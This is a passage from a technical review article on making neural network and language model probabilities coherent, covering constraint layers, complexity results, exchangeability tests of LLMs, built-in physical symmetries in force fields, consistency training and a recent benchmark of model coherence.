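CASPER is faster because it guarantees less. It takes the variables in a fixed order and works out which values are still permitted given the earlier choices. If the network's most probable value isn't permitted, CASPER adjusts the probabilities just enough to rank the best permitted value first, so the values it chooses always obey the rules. On 30 × 30 maps, all of CASPER's routes were valid, compared with 6.4% of the plain network's, but only 12.1% of CASPER's routes were optimal. CASPER also handled addition with up to 1,024 digits within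 the time limit. Its compilation step can still take exponential time when many variables constrain one another.

The probabilities, however, need not satisfy the rules. In an example from the paper, a shape must be yellow, but the network gives yellow 0.3 and the other two colours 0.5 and 0.2. CASPER changes these to 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. Yellow now has the highest probability, but the forbidden colours still total 0.595. A semantic probabilistic layer would give yellow a probability of 1. CASPER's guarantee is enough for a program that uses only the chosen colour, but not for one that uses the probabilities as prices.

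Konathala and colleagues also show that CASPER's gains depend largely on using the layer at test time, since training through it did not teach the network the rule. On the smaller maps, adding CASPER to an already trained network raised the share of optimal routes from 59.7% to 78.3%, nearly as high as training with it from the start (78.7%). A network trained with CASPER but tested without it found optimal routes in 57.8% of cases, and only 60.5% of its routes were valid.

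### Rules about continuous quantities

*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to rules that combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". Such rules can describe where a car may drive in an area with several obstacles, which is hard to describe with yes-or-no variables.

The calculation is the same as before, with an integral in place of the sum. Suppose a position is equally likely to be anywhere in a square with sides of length 2, so the density is 1/4. If the constraint excludes a triangle of area 0.5 within the square, the layer sets the density to zero inside the triangle and divides the density in the rest of the square by the remaining probability, 3.5/4. That density rises to 1/3.5, or about 0.286.

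A uniform density would be a poor forecast, so the network sets the coefficients of a polynomial, which can take many shapes and can still be integrated exactly. The program divides the permitted area into simple pieces and integrates over them once, before training, then reuses the result for every input. For the most complex polynomial and a detailed campus map, the integration took 17 seconds on one graphics processor.

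The group tested the layer on drone footage of people and vehicles on the Stanford campus, predicting later positions from part of a trajectory. A network with an ordinary mixture of Gaussians put between 14% and 21% of its probability in forbidden areas such as buildings. DeepSeaProbLog, which trains a network to respect the rules, put 36% and 49% there in the two scenes. The new layer put none there and gave the actual positions a higher likelihood. But these forecasts had only two dimensions, and exact integration gets much harder as the number of dimensions grows.

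### Someone has to declare the variables and rules

Kurscheidt and colleagues marked the forbidden areas by hand. This is typical of the method, since a circuit covers only the variables that its designer chose and a constraint layer enforces only the rules that someone wrote down. The photograph model assigns no probability to the cat being asleep. If a user asks about "a feline", someone must decide that this means A.

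Enforcing a mistaken rule can be worse than having no rule. Suppose the rule is that every cat is an animal, and a photograph of a cat-shaped cushion is labeled "cat" but not "animal". The layer gives that combination of labels a probability of zero, and training cannot raise it. Semantic loss only penalizes violations of the rule, so if the penalty is small, the model can still learn from data that contradict it. Lazzari and colleagues suggest using semantic loss when the rules are unreliable.

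### Why exact coherence can be hard to compute

Even with the right variables and rules, the computation may be impractical. A Bayesian network is a model that gives each variable's probability in terms of a few others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, which means that a method that was fast in every case would also quickly solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. Suppose some variables are fair coin flips, and another is true exactly when the flips satisfy a logical formula. The probability that this variable is true is above zero if and only if the formula has a solution, so computing it quickly would also quickly settle whether a solution exists.

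Multiplying the same probability by 2ⁿ gives the number of solutions. Exact inference is therefore as hard as counting solutions, and counting problems of this kind form the class #P. Dan Roth proved this in 1996 and showed that even approximating the answer to within a constant factor is NP-hard. The coin flips are independent, so the difficulty comes from the formula. Semantic loss is therefore #P-hard to compute in general, even though it treats the outputs as independent.

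Checking someone else's probabilities is a different problem, known as probabilistic satisfiability. The task is to decide whether any joint distribution fits a list of probabilities for logical formulas. For example, no distribution fits P(A) = 0.41, P(B) = 0.31 and P(A implies B) = 1. By de Finetti's theorem, a distribution exists exactly when no opponent can guarantee a profit by betting at the listed probabilities. George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that the problem is NP-complete. If a distribution exists, there is one that uses at most one more possible world than the number of formulas, so a proposed solution is easy to check. Finding it may require a search through 2ⁿ worlds, where n is the number of atomic propositions.

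Approximating a difficult model with a circuit is also NP-hard in general. Leland and Choi (2025) prove this in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, and the result holds for any kind of model that computes marginal probabilities quickly. To see why, take any logical formula and list its solutions, each with an extra bit set to 1. Add one more entry with the bit set to 0, and make all the entries equally likely. If the formula has no solutions, the bit is never 1. If it has k solutions, the bit is 1 with probability k/(k + 1), which is at least 1/2. A model whose error was less than 1/4 for every event would put this probability below 1/4 in the first case and above 1/4 in the second. Computing this one marginal probability would quickly reveal whether the formula has a solution, so finding the model must be at least as hard as solving the formula.

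Leland and Choi also show that requiring determinism can make a circuit much larger. They construct distributions over n² variables that a decomposable circuit of roughly n² size can represent. Any circuit that is also deterministic must be exponentially large in n, even if it only has to approximate the distribution to within a small fixed error.

### Coherence can be cheap if the model is simple

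These are worst-case results, and many practical rules have enough repeated structure to compile well. The results also concern models that can represent complicated distributions. Coherence alone can require very little computation. Consider a system that fixes every variable as true or false and gives that assignment probability 1. To find the probability of any formula, it substitutes the values and reports 1 or 0. Its answers are coherent because they come from a single joint distribution, and each takes time proportional to the length of the formula. But the system is useless for forecasting, because it is certain about everything and learns nothing.

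A less extreme version stores a thousand worlds with different weights and computes a formula's probability by adding up the weights of the worlds in which it is true. This is still coherent over every formula and can express some uncertainty, but it takes a thousand times as much computation. It also gives a probability of zero to any formula that is true in none of the stored worlds, and thirty binary variables allow more than a billion worlds. If the worlds also have to obey a complicated set of rules, finding even one that does can be NP-hard.

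These models therefore trade off coherence, expressiveness and speed. Next-token models are too slow for some queries, such as filling a gap, and masked models are fast but can be incoherent. Probabilistic circuits are coherent and fast for the queries they support, but they can't represent every distribution compactly.

### Coherence in the limit

The conflict is more severe in mathematics, because the axioms of probability require every logical truth to have probability 1. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that a theory such as Peano arithmetic can prove the output of any computation that eventually stops, so a fully coherent agent that reasons about arithmetic must already be certain of that output. For example, it would have to be certain of the trillionth digit of π, even if it had never had time to calculate it.

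*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this standard with one that a computable process can meet. Its algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and keeps revising these probabilities, which serve as market prices. Roughly, the new standard requires that no trading strategy a computer could carry out in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

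Coherence then follows in the limit. If a price kept moving up and down forever, a trader could buy low and sell high without end, so every price must settle. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a similar argument, based on Dutch books, that the final prices form a coherent distribution. For example, if one statement implies another, the first can't have a higher final probability than the second.

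On any particular day, though, the prices can still conflict. A trader may be able to make a small profit from them before the algorithm corrects the error, and the theorem gives no general limit on how long the correction takes. Unlike a circuit, the algorithm covers every statement in its language without a fixed list of variables, but it is far too slow for practical use.

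## Symmetries built into a network compared with symmetries learned from data

A constraint layer guarantees a rule that semantic loss only encourages. Symmetries allow a similar comparison, because developers have built them into some networks and trained others to respect them. A symmetry is a change to the input that should leave the output unchanged or change it in a matching way. For example, shuffling a list of past patients should not change the forecast for the next one, and rotating a molecule should rotate the forces on its atoms.

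### Forecasts that should not depend on order

Suppose a drug trial has recorded whether 50 patients recovered from a headache, and a model has to forecast the results of 50 more. If the order of the patients carries no information, the model should give any sequence of outcomes the same probability as every reordering of it. Statisticians call this exchangeability:

P(z₁, …, zₙ) = P(z_σ(1), …, z_σ(n)) for every reordering σ

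Exchangeability implies the martingale property. Given the same records, the forecast for the next patient must equal the forecast for any later patient:

P(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = P(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ)

If the model simulates an outcome for the next patient, adds it to the records and forecasts again, the new forecast may be higher or lower, but its expected value equals the present forecast.

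A next-token model can violate both properties. Let y stand for a recovery and n for no recovery, and suppose the model gives the first patient a 0.5 chance of recovering. It gives the second patient a 0.7 chance if the first recovered and a 0.5 chance otherwise. The strings yy, yn, ny and nn then have probabilities of 0.35, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.25. These sum to one, but yn and ny have different probabilities, so the model isn't exchangeable. The forecast starts at 0.5, but the expected next forecast is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6.

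Giving yn and ny different probabilities does not allow a sure loss if being first or second matters. But suppose the order only reflects how a user typed the names. "Ann recovered and Ben did not" is yn if Ann is listed first and ny if Ben is. The model then gives the same event probabilities of both 0.15 and 0.25, which allows a sure loss of 0.10.

The chain rule guarantees something similar for each particular patient. The model's forecast for the second patient, for example, is 0.6 before the first result and either 0.7 or 0.5 afterwards, which averages 0.6. But the chain rule doesn't make the second patient's forecast equal the first's. A standard language model reads its tokens in order and has information about their positions, so it can treat early and late records differently.

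### What tests of language models found

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property on models from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4. They showed each model a list of outcomes from a known random process, had it continue the list many times, and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian model. After seeing 50 coin flips, most models, with the main exception of GPT-4, stayed within the expected range when they generated 25 more. Violations were more frequent when the models generated 100 more. In the main test with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on synthetic medical records.

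The models in this study are now old, but among them greater capability did not automatically bring this kind of coherence. On the coin flips, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the largest GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may have contributed. They also point out that small errors accumulate over a long continuation. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one within 100 steps.

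Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested newer models on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked a model to write a long list of answers to the same question, each sampled from the model's own probabilities. Since the model learns nothing new about the question, its average forecast should stay the same. Llama-3.1-8B's average forecast shifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. OLMo-3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, showed the same pattern.

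One remedy was to ask the question in the usual way and put a few of the answers in the prompt as "seeds". The other was to fine-tune the model with a loss that trains its forecast for an earlier answer to match its average forecast for a later one. This second remedy substantially reduced drift in both models the group fine-tuned, including on two benchmarks not used for training.

Kim and colleagues also prove that if training brings the forecasts for every pair of steps close together, the process is close to a martingale. This depends on training succeeding, so it isn't a guarantee by construction. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two forecasts is at most 0.01, the proof still allows an answer's probability to differ between them by about 0.07. In training, the group compared forecasts only up to six answers ahead.

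The accuracy results cast doubt on the group's description of the settled forecast as the model's true belief. Without seeds, answers based on Llama's long lists were right 46.0% of the time on a short version of MMLU and 50.0% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 61.2% and 78.0% for direct questions. With five seeds, the lists did about as well as direct questions. Fine-tuning then left accuracy about the same and had mixed effects on calibration. Llama's calibration error fell from 0.197 to 0.067 on CommonsenseQA but rose from 0.128 to 0.157 on the short MMLU.

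### Networks that ignore order by design

A network's forecast doesn't depend on the order of its records if the network converts each record into a vector, adds the vectors and computes the forecast from the total. This holds for any weights, because addition gives the same total in any order. A transformer can treat its inputs as a set if its designers leave out position information and let every token attend to every other. Some predictors for tables, such as TabPFN, treat the rows of known examples this way.

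This guarantee is narrower than exchangeability. The model that gave yn a probability of 0.15 and ny 0.25 never conditioned on more than one past record, so its forecasts could not depend on the order of past records. A set-based network could produce exactly those forecasts. Shuffling the known cases would not change its forecasts, but if it generated new cases one at a time, their joint probability could still depend on the order in which they appeared.

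The network can also guarantee exchangeability by outputting a mixture. Suppose it gives equal weight to two possible recovery rates, 0.3 and 0.8, and treats patients as independent once the rate is fixed. Then yn has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.185, and so does ny. The forecast for the first patient is 0.55. The forecast for the second patient is 0.664 if the first recovers and 0.411 otherwise, and the weighted average of these is 0.55 × 0.664 + 0.45 × 0.411 = 0.55. Any other weights and rates also give an exchangeable distribution. De Finetti proved that every exchangeable sequence that can continue forever is a mixture of this kind, possibly over infinitely many rates.

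If recovery rates improved during the trial, the mixture could not represent the trend because it assumes exchangeability, but an ordinary language model could.

### Rotations at increasing scale

Physical symmetries are easier to study, because the laws of physics say exactly which ones hold. A network f is equivariant to a transformation g if transforming the input transforms the output in the same way:

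f(g · x) = g · f(x)

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested whether building symmetries into a network still helps when data and compute are plentiful. Each network received the positions of 3 to 10 rigid objects at two moments as they fell and collided, and predicted their positions at a third. The symmetries were rotations, reflections and shifts of the whole scene. Gravity would break the rotation symmetry if "down" were fixed, so the researchers made the direction of gravity an input and rotated it with everything else.

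"Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?" compared an ordinary transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has a similar design but is equivariant for any weights. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant network's error was about half the ordinary one's at every training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. According to the fitted curves, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its error.

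But the 13-fold figure counts idealized operations, and the equivariant network's software used the hardware less efficiently. Two networks with the same count could differ by as much as a factor of ten in training time, so the practical advantage could be much smaller. The fitted error ratio also falls, from about 2.3 at the smallest compute budget to 1.8 at the largest. If the curves continued, the two networks would have equal error at around 10²⁷ operations, but that is far beyond the data, and the curves are uncertain enough that the ratio could be constant.

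The group then fixed the compute budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of data. The equivariant network's advantage grew substantially when data was scarce. Data augmentation, which here meant randomly transforming each scene every time it was used, closed this gap if training repeated the data thousands of times. When training used each scene only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network stayed ahead. This suggests that augmentation can make up for the data that a built-in symmetry saves, but not necessarily for the compute.

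The ordinary transformer also had some built-in structure. Neither network used token positions, so both were equivariant to the order of the tokens. Both had a final step that moved each object as a rigid whole, which had substantially improved accuracy in early trials. The experiment therefore compared networks with and without one particular symmetry.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, moved from built-in symmetry to learned symmetry. AlphaFold 2 had rotational symmetry built into the part that places atoms in space, while AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, uses an ordinary network there and trains it on randomly rotated structures. Brehmer and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3's developers found no benefit from an equivariant architecture. AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can do without the built-in symmetry, but much else changed between the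 two versions, so its success doesn't show how much that symmetry helped.

### Forces that come from one energy

Simulations of atoms offer a clearer test, because the same network can either have a property built in or learn it. The program repeatedly computes the force on every atom and moves the atoms a tiny step. In physics, the forces come from a single function, the potential energy V, which depends on the positions r of all the atoms:

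force on atom j = −∂V/∂rⱼ

An energy-based network computes the potential energy V and differentiates it to get the forces, while a direct network outputs the forces. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, estimate that differentiation makes a network take two to three times as long to run and three times as long to train.

If the forces come from one energy, the work they do around any closed path is zero. This is the loop condition, with work in place of differences in preference. A direct network can violate it. Suppose a particle on a flat surface feels an upward force equal to its horizontal coordinate x, and no sideways force. It moves right along the bottom of a unit square, up the right side where x = 1, left along the top and down the left side where x = 0. It gains 1 unit of energy on the way up and none on the other three sides, so each circuit returns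 it to its starting point with 1 more unit of energy, as in a money pump.

For forces that come from a smooth energy, the effect of moving atom i on the force on atom j must equal the effect of moving atom j on the force on atom i. Bigi and colleagues measured how far direct networks depart from this condition. Their measure, λ, runs from 0 to 1 and gives the size of the mismatch relative to all such effects. For water, their best direct network had λ = 0.004 and ORB, a general-purpose direct model, had λ = 0.015, so by this measure both had almost learned the condition.

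The small mismatch still ruined simulations of water at constant energy. With energy-based forces, the temperature fluctuated around its starting value, as it should. With the best direct network, the water heated up by about 7 degrees every picosecond (a trillionth of a second), and useful simulations can last a thousand picoseconds. With ORB, the water heated up about ten times faster, although ORB had not been trained on this dataset.

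A thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold the temperature steady, can remove the excess heat. The table shows how far temperatures were from the target of 300 K under different thermostats. A local thermostat acts on each atom separately, and a global one acts on the total energy of motion.

| Forces | Thermostat | All atoms | Hydrogen | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | local, weak | +12.8 K | +11.2 K | +16.2 K |
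| Direct | local, strong | +0.1 K | 0.0 K | +0.2 K |
| Direct | global, strong | +0.3 K | −4.4 K | +9.9 K |
| Direct (ORB) | global, strong | +1.0 K | +36.2 K | −70 K |
| Energy-based | global, strong | +0.1 K | −0.4 K | +1.0 K |
| Both kinds | global, strong | 0.0 K | −0.1 K | +0.1 K |

The strong local thermostat gets the temperatures right but slows the diffusion of the molecules by a factor of about five. A simulation then needs more steps to explore the same range of arrangements, which cancels the speed gain from direct forces. The global thermostat hardly disturbs the motion, but the correct average temperature it produces hides the fact that the hydrogen and oxygen atoms settle at different temperatures.

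The last row comes from a network with both kinds of output. The simulation uses the direct forces at most steps and applies a correction from the energy-based forces every eighth step. Its results were almost indistinguishable from a fully energy-based simulation, and it was only about 20% slower than using direct forces alone. Developers can also shorten training by starting with direct forces and switching to energy-based forces at the end.

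The built-in property did not reduce accuracy in this study. Trained on both energies and forces, the direct network had about 28% more force error than the energy-based one. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) notes, however, that direct models sometimes have lower errors on benchmarks, plausibly because they can fit energies and forces separately. But benchmark errors are measured on single arrangements of atoms, while the heating only appears over a long run. *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026) says that this problem limits direct methods to simulations too short for realistic uses, and proposes a way to speed up simulations while conserving energy.

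Computing forces by differentiating an energy doesn't always guarantee that a simulation conserves energy. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) tested an energy-based network in which each atom interacts with a fixed number of nearest neighbours. When one atom replaces another on the list of neighbours, the computed energy can jump, and the forces don't account for the jump. This network failed to conserve energy in a 100-picosecond simulation, while a version whose list of neighbours changed smoothly succeeded. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) limits the guarantee to differentiable energies that don't change with time, and to the precision of the arithmetic. It adds that designers could build energy conservation into a network that predicts forces directly.

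### Why rotations are easier to learn than energy conservation

The main network in the water experiments learned rotational symmetry from randomly rotated examples rather than having it built in. Bigi and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learned symmetry had a negligible or easily controlled effect on the simulated properties. The same network could therefore learn one physical property well enough for practical use but needed another built in.

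One reason is that a developer can demonstrate rotations directly, by rotating the atoms and the correct forces together to make a new training example. Energy conservation cannot be demonstrated this way, because it relates the derivatives of the forces at each arrangement of atoms. A developer can penalize λ, but computing it exactly for N atoms takes 3N evaluations, or 300 for 100 atoms.

A program can reduce a rotation error by running the network on several rotated copies of its input and averaging the results. But the heating error adds up as the simulation goes on, so a tiny mismatch at each step can become large.

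### Does scale make built-in structure obsolete?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use growing computing power eventually outperform methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. Pres and colleagues make a similar argument about building symmetries and other structure into networks. They write that such approaches have often gained little compared with scale and have "often been rendered obsolete by more general architectures". They would rather train models to give consistent answers than constrain how models compute them.

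If this is a claim about accuracy, the evidence is mixed. AlphaFold 3 supports it, but the experiment on rigid objects does not, at least up to 10¹⁹ operations. Brehmer and colleagues tested only one task, and they note that the largest language models of 2024 used about a million times as many operations. Their result shows that plentiful data need not remove the advantage of a built-in symmetry, but it doesn't show whether the advantage persists at that scale.

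It looks weaker as a claim about coherence itself. The correct forces all come from one energy, so a more accurate direct network will usually violate the loop condition less. Bigi and colleagues expect larger datasets and better networks to reduce the problem. But errors accumulate, so longer simulations can tolerate only smaller violations. In the water experiments, λ = 0.004 was still far too much. An incoherent agent trading with an opponent would face a harder test, because the opponent would look for loops to exploit, while a simulation only drifts into loops that gain energy.

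The case for relying on scale is even weaker for language models, because their training text doesn't have to be exchangeable. People write differently at the start and end of a list, so even perfect text prediction would not by itself remove the dependence on order. Fine-tuning for order invariance worked better than waiting for it to appear.

Built-in structure can also sometimes be combined with scale. The simulation that used both kinds of forces kept most of the speed of a direct network and still conserved energy almost perfectly. Building in a property seems most worthwhile when the property is exactly true, enforcing it requires only modest extra computation, and violations can accumulate. Energy conservation meets all three conditions. Rotational symmetry is also exactly true, but learning it from data is often good enough.

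### From exact symmetries to sameness of meaning

Rotations can be written down, and combining or reversing them always gives another rotation, so they form what mathematicians call a group. A network designer can use this group to build a layer that treats every rotation correctly, including those absent from the training data. For language models, the most useful symmetry would be between wordings, so that two questions with the same meaning always got the same answer. But nobody has a comparable list of changes that preserve meaning, and whether a change preserves it can depend on the question. Replacing "dog" with "puppy", for example, changes the answer to some questions but not others.

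Approximate sameness creates a further problem. Consider these statements:

- The meeting starts at 9:00.
- The meeting starts at about 9:00.
- The meeting starts at around nine in the morning.
- The meeting starts in the morning.

Many people would accept each statement as a paraphrase of the one before it, but the last contains much less information than the first. A network that gave exactly the same answers after every such step would have to treat the first and last statements alike, so it could no longer identify a user who arrives at 9:30 as late. Closeness in meaning lacks the transitivity that exact invariance requires.

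Pres and colleagues' method doesn't need a group. They start from a relation between inputs, such as "these two questions mean the same", and penalize the model if its outputs don't have the matching relation. A language model can judge both relations, and they argue that judging them is much easier than producing consistent answers. Training can tolerate some wrong judgments, because a penalty only pushes the model towards agreement. But the resulting coherence is learned and depends on the judge and on the pairs of questions that the developers try.

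The physics results carry over more directly to the parts of language tasks that have exact symmetries. One such symmetry is reordering the options in a multiple-choice question, as long as no option refers to another (as "none of the above" does). Another is reordering independent examples in a prompt. Andrews describes a related case, where a program generates events from a list of mutually exclusive possibilities and so can determine every logical relation between them without interpreting any text.

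A developer could extend such a guarantee to free text by translating each question into a standard form and giving the answering network only that form. Any two wordings with the same translation would get the same answer, whatever the answering network's weights. However, the translator would probably be a learned model. If it gave two different questions the same form, the answering network could not tell them apart, and training that network further would not correct the mistake.

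## What training achieves for the consistency of free-text answers

A language model has no layer that makes its free-text answers consistent with one another, so any consistency has to come from training. Ordinary training produces some consistency as a by-product of accuracy. Developers can also train for consistency directly.

### Why accuracy brings some coherence with it

In supervised training, a model learns to give recorded answers a high probability. In reinforcement learning, it produces answers of its own and receives a reward for each. Pres and colleagues write both objectives as sums with one term per question:

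- supervised: Σ log p(y | x), over questions x with recorded answers y
- reinforcement: Σ (expected reward of the model's answer to x), over questions x

Neither sum contains a term that depends on two answers. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and training scores a model's forecasts of rain and no rain separately by squared error. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5 have the same expected loss as forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3, because each forecast differs from the true probability by 0.1, even though the first pair adds up to 1.2 and the second to 1.

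Training can improve coherence by making forecasts more accurate, because the correct probabilities agree with each other. If the forecasts for an event and its negation are each within 0.05 of the correct values, their sum must be within 0.1 of one. Greater accuracy therefore limits how incoherent the forecasts can be. But this doesn't help on questions that the model answers badly, and it doesn't apply when the training data conflict.

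### Three ways to train for agreement

To score related answers together, Pres and colleagues define a consistency function, φ. In its simplest form, φ is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. E[φ] is its average over related questions and the answers that the model might give. If L(θ) is the ordinary objective for a model with weights θ, training can use φ in three ways:

- Hard constraint: maximise L(θ), allowing only weights for which E[φ] = 0.
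- Penalty: maximise L(θ) + λE[φ], where λ sets how much consistency counts.
- Projection: maximise L(θ) − min KL(q ‖ p_θ), where q ranges over the distributions that give only consistent answers, and KL measures how far the model's distribution p_θ is from q.

(The published formula for the third adds the distance. This must be a slip, since the aim is to bring the model closer to a consistent distribution.)

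Suppose a model says "yes" to "Will it rain tomorrow?" with probability 0.7, and "yes" to "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" with probability 0.6. The answers conflict if both are "yes" (probability 0.42) or both are "no" (probability 0.12), so E[φ] is −0.54. The nearest consistent distribution drops the conflicting pairs and rescales the other two, which gives rain a probability of 0.28/0.46, or about 0.61, and dry weather about 0.39. This distribution's distance from the model's is −ln 0.46, or about 0.78. The calculation is the same as for semantic loss, but applied to whole answers instead of labels.

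In this example, even a model with coherent probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would give conflicting answers 42% of the time, because it draws each answer separately. Only a model that gives rain a probability of 0 or 1 can reach E[φ] = 0. Repeating the projection would move the probability of rain from 0.61 to 0.71, then to 0.85, and on towards 1, unless the ordinary objective prevented this. A developer who wants coherent probabilities should instead have the model write its probabilities as numbers and define φ on those, for example by requiring the two to sum to one.

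### Why a hard constraint in training is not a guarantee

The consistency constraint covers the related questions in the training set. Only some weights satisfy it, and training searches for them, which would be unnecessary if the architecture guaranteed consistency.

Even if training satisfies the constraint perfectly, the model can still contradict itself on a question it has not seen. Suppose developers test 1,000 new pairs of questions from the same source and find no conflicts. The true rate of conflict could still be as high as about 0.3% (at the 95% confidence level), or 3,000 conflicts in a million pairs. The test puts no limit on the rate for questions from a different source, and an opponent trying to exploit the model would look for those questions.

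Pres and colleagues hope that training on some kinds of consistency will carry over to others, much as training on some instructions teaches a model to follow new ones. They claim only that training can reduce specific failures, not that language models should be perfectly consistent.

### A penalty that is zero only for coherent probabilities

A developer who uses φ has to decide which relations between answers to check. For probabilities, Andrews proposes a penalty that covers all of them. A program starts with a list of basic possibilities, such as the four combinations of rain or no rain in Boston and New York. It builds events E₁, …, Eₙ from this list, so it knows every logical relation between them. The model takes a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, and gives each event a probability pᵢ. The program then calculates

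L(p) = max over b of [ min over ω of Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ) ], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here bᵢ is an opponent's stake on event Eᵢ, negative if the opponent sells the bet, and ω runs over the basic possibilities. The term 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if Eᵢ happens in ω and 0 otherwise. L(p) is thus the guaranteed profit per unit staked, which was 0.15 for the rain forecasts of 0.7 and 0.6. Computing L(p) means solving a linear program, which standard software does efficiently.

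Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to rain in Boston, 0.4 to rain in New York and 0.95 to rain in at least one of them. The opponent sells the model the third ticket for 0.95 and buys the other two from it for a total of 0.90. If it rains in either city, the opponent pays out 1 and collects at least 1. The guaranteed profit is 0.05 on three tickets, so L(p) is 0.05/3, or about 0.017.

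By the duality theorem of linear programming, the penalty L(p) is also the smallest ε for which some coherent set of probabilities lies within ε of every number the model gave. The penalty is therefore zero exactly when the model's answers are coherent. In the example, 0.517, 0.417 and 0.933 are coherent, and each is 0.017 from the model's answer.

Checking selected rules can miss conflicts that this penalty detects. Suppose a model gives each of three bills a 0.5 chance of passing, and gives each pair a 0.9 chance that one passes and the other fails. The forecasts for any two bills are coherent. But at least two of the three bills must have the same outcome, so at most two of the three pairs can differ, and the three pair probabilities can sum to at most 2. They sum to 2.7, so the penalty is 0.7/3, or about 0.23.

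The penalty applies only to the answers that the program collects, and a penalty of zero on one batch of questions doesn't imply zero on the next. The computation required also grows with the number of basic possibilities, which can double with every extra yes-or-no event. Andrews suggests having a second model search for new problems that the first is likely to fail, and counting disagreements between paraphrases as violations. He reports no model trained this way.

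### How coherent current models are

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, published in October, tested seven recent models on the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z), over the possible values z of some hidden fact

In one item, the context describes three sources that have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and how often each has been right. The hidden fact is whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. By the law of total probability, the direct answer to "Will the plant close?" must equal 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

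Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call, so that the model could not see its other answers. Other items asked about faults in a machine, or about claims consisting of several linked statements with invented names. Some contexts gave every probability as a number, while others used phrases such as "most sources are careful". The law applies in both cases, because the test compares a model's answers only with each other. Potash measured the residual, which is the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one, in log-odds. Near a probability of 0.5, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

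A residual can come from random variation, so Potash asked some questions in three wordings. Residuals of 0.3, −0.3 and 0 on an item would average zero, which suggests noise. With residuals of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.35, the conflict would be present in every wording. The persistent residual estimates the typical size of conflicts that remain across wordings, after subtracting the noise left in an average of three.

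| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
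| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The best two models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, which is close enough for many uses. But four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, had persistent residuals clearly above zero. Claude Opus 5.5's estimate of zero has a wide interval, so the model may still have some persistent conflict.

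GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but for different reasons. GLM's conflicts mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's conflicts varied about as much with the wording, but they were centered on values other than zero, so averaging would remove only part of them. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few. In most models, the direction of the persistent errors differed between items, so no fixed correction would remove them.

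The models did best when the item was a plain calculation. When every number was given, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055 on the items about machine faults or single claims. On the linked claims with verbal descriptions, the mean residual ranged from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. This fits the idea that coherence comes from accuracy, since a model that works out each probability correctly will be coherent even though it answers each question separately.

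Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens, but they differ from the others in many other ways. Potash therefore compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. The seven correlations between reasoning length and the size of the residual were between −0.08 and 0.13, and none was clearly different from zero.

The models had little trouble with simpler rules. The probabilities they gave for all the values of a hidden fact, or for an event and its negation, typically summed to within 0.02 of one. They also did well on questions about what would happen if someone changed how batteries were charged. In one mistake, DeepSeek gave batteries on a slow charger a 0.6735 chance of keeping their capacity, which was the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Its answers to the component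 questions were all correct and implied 0.605, the right answer for a battery picked at random, but nothing forced its direct answer to agree with them.

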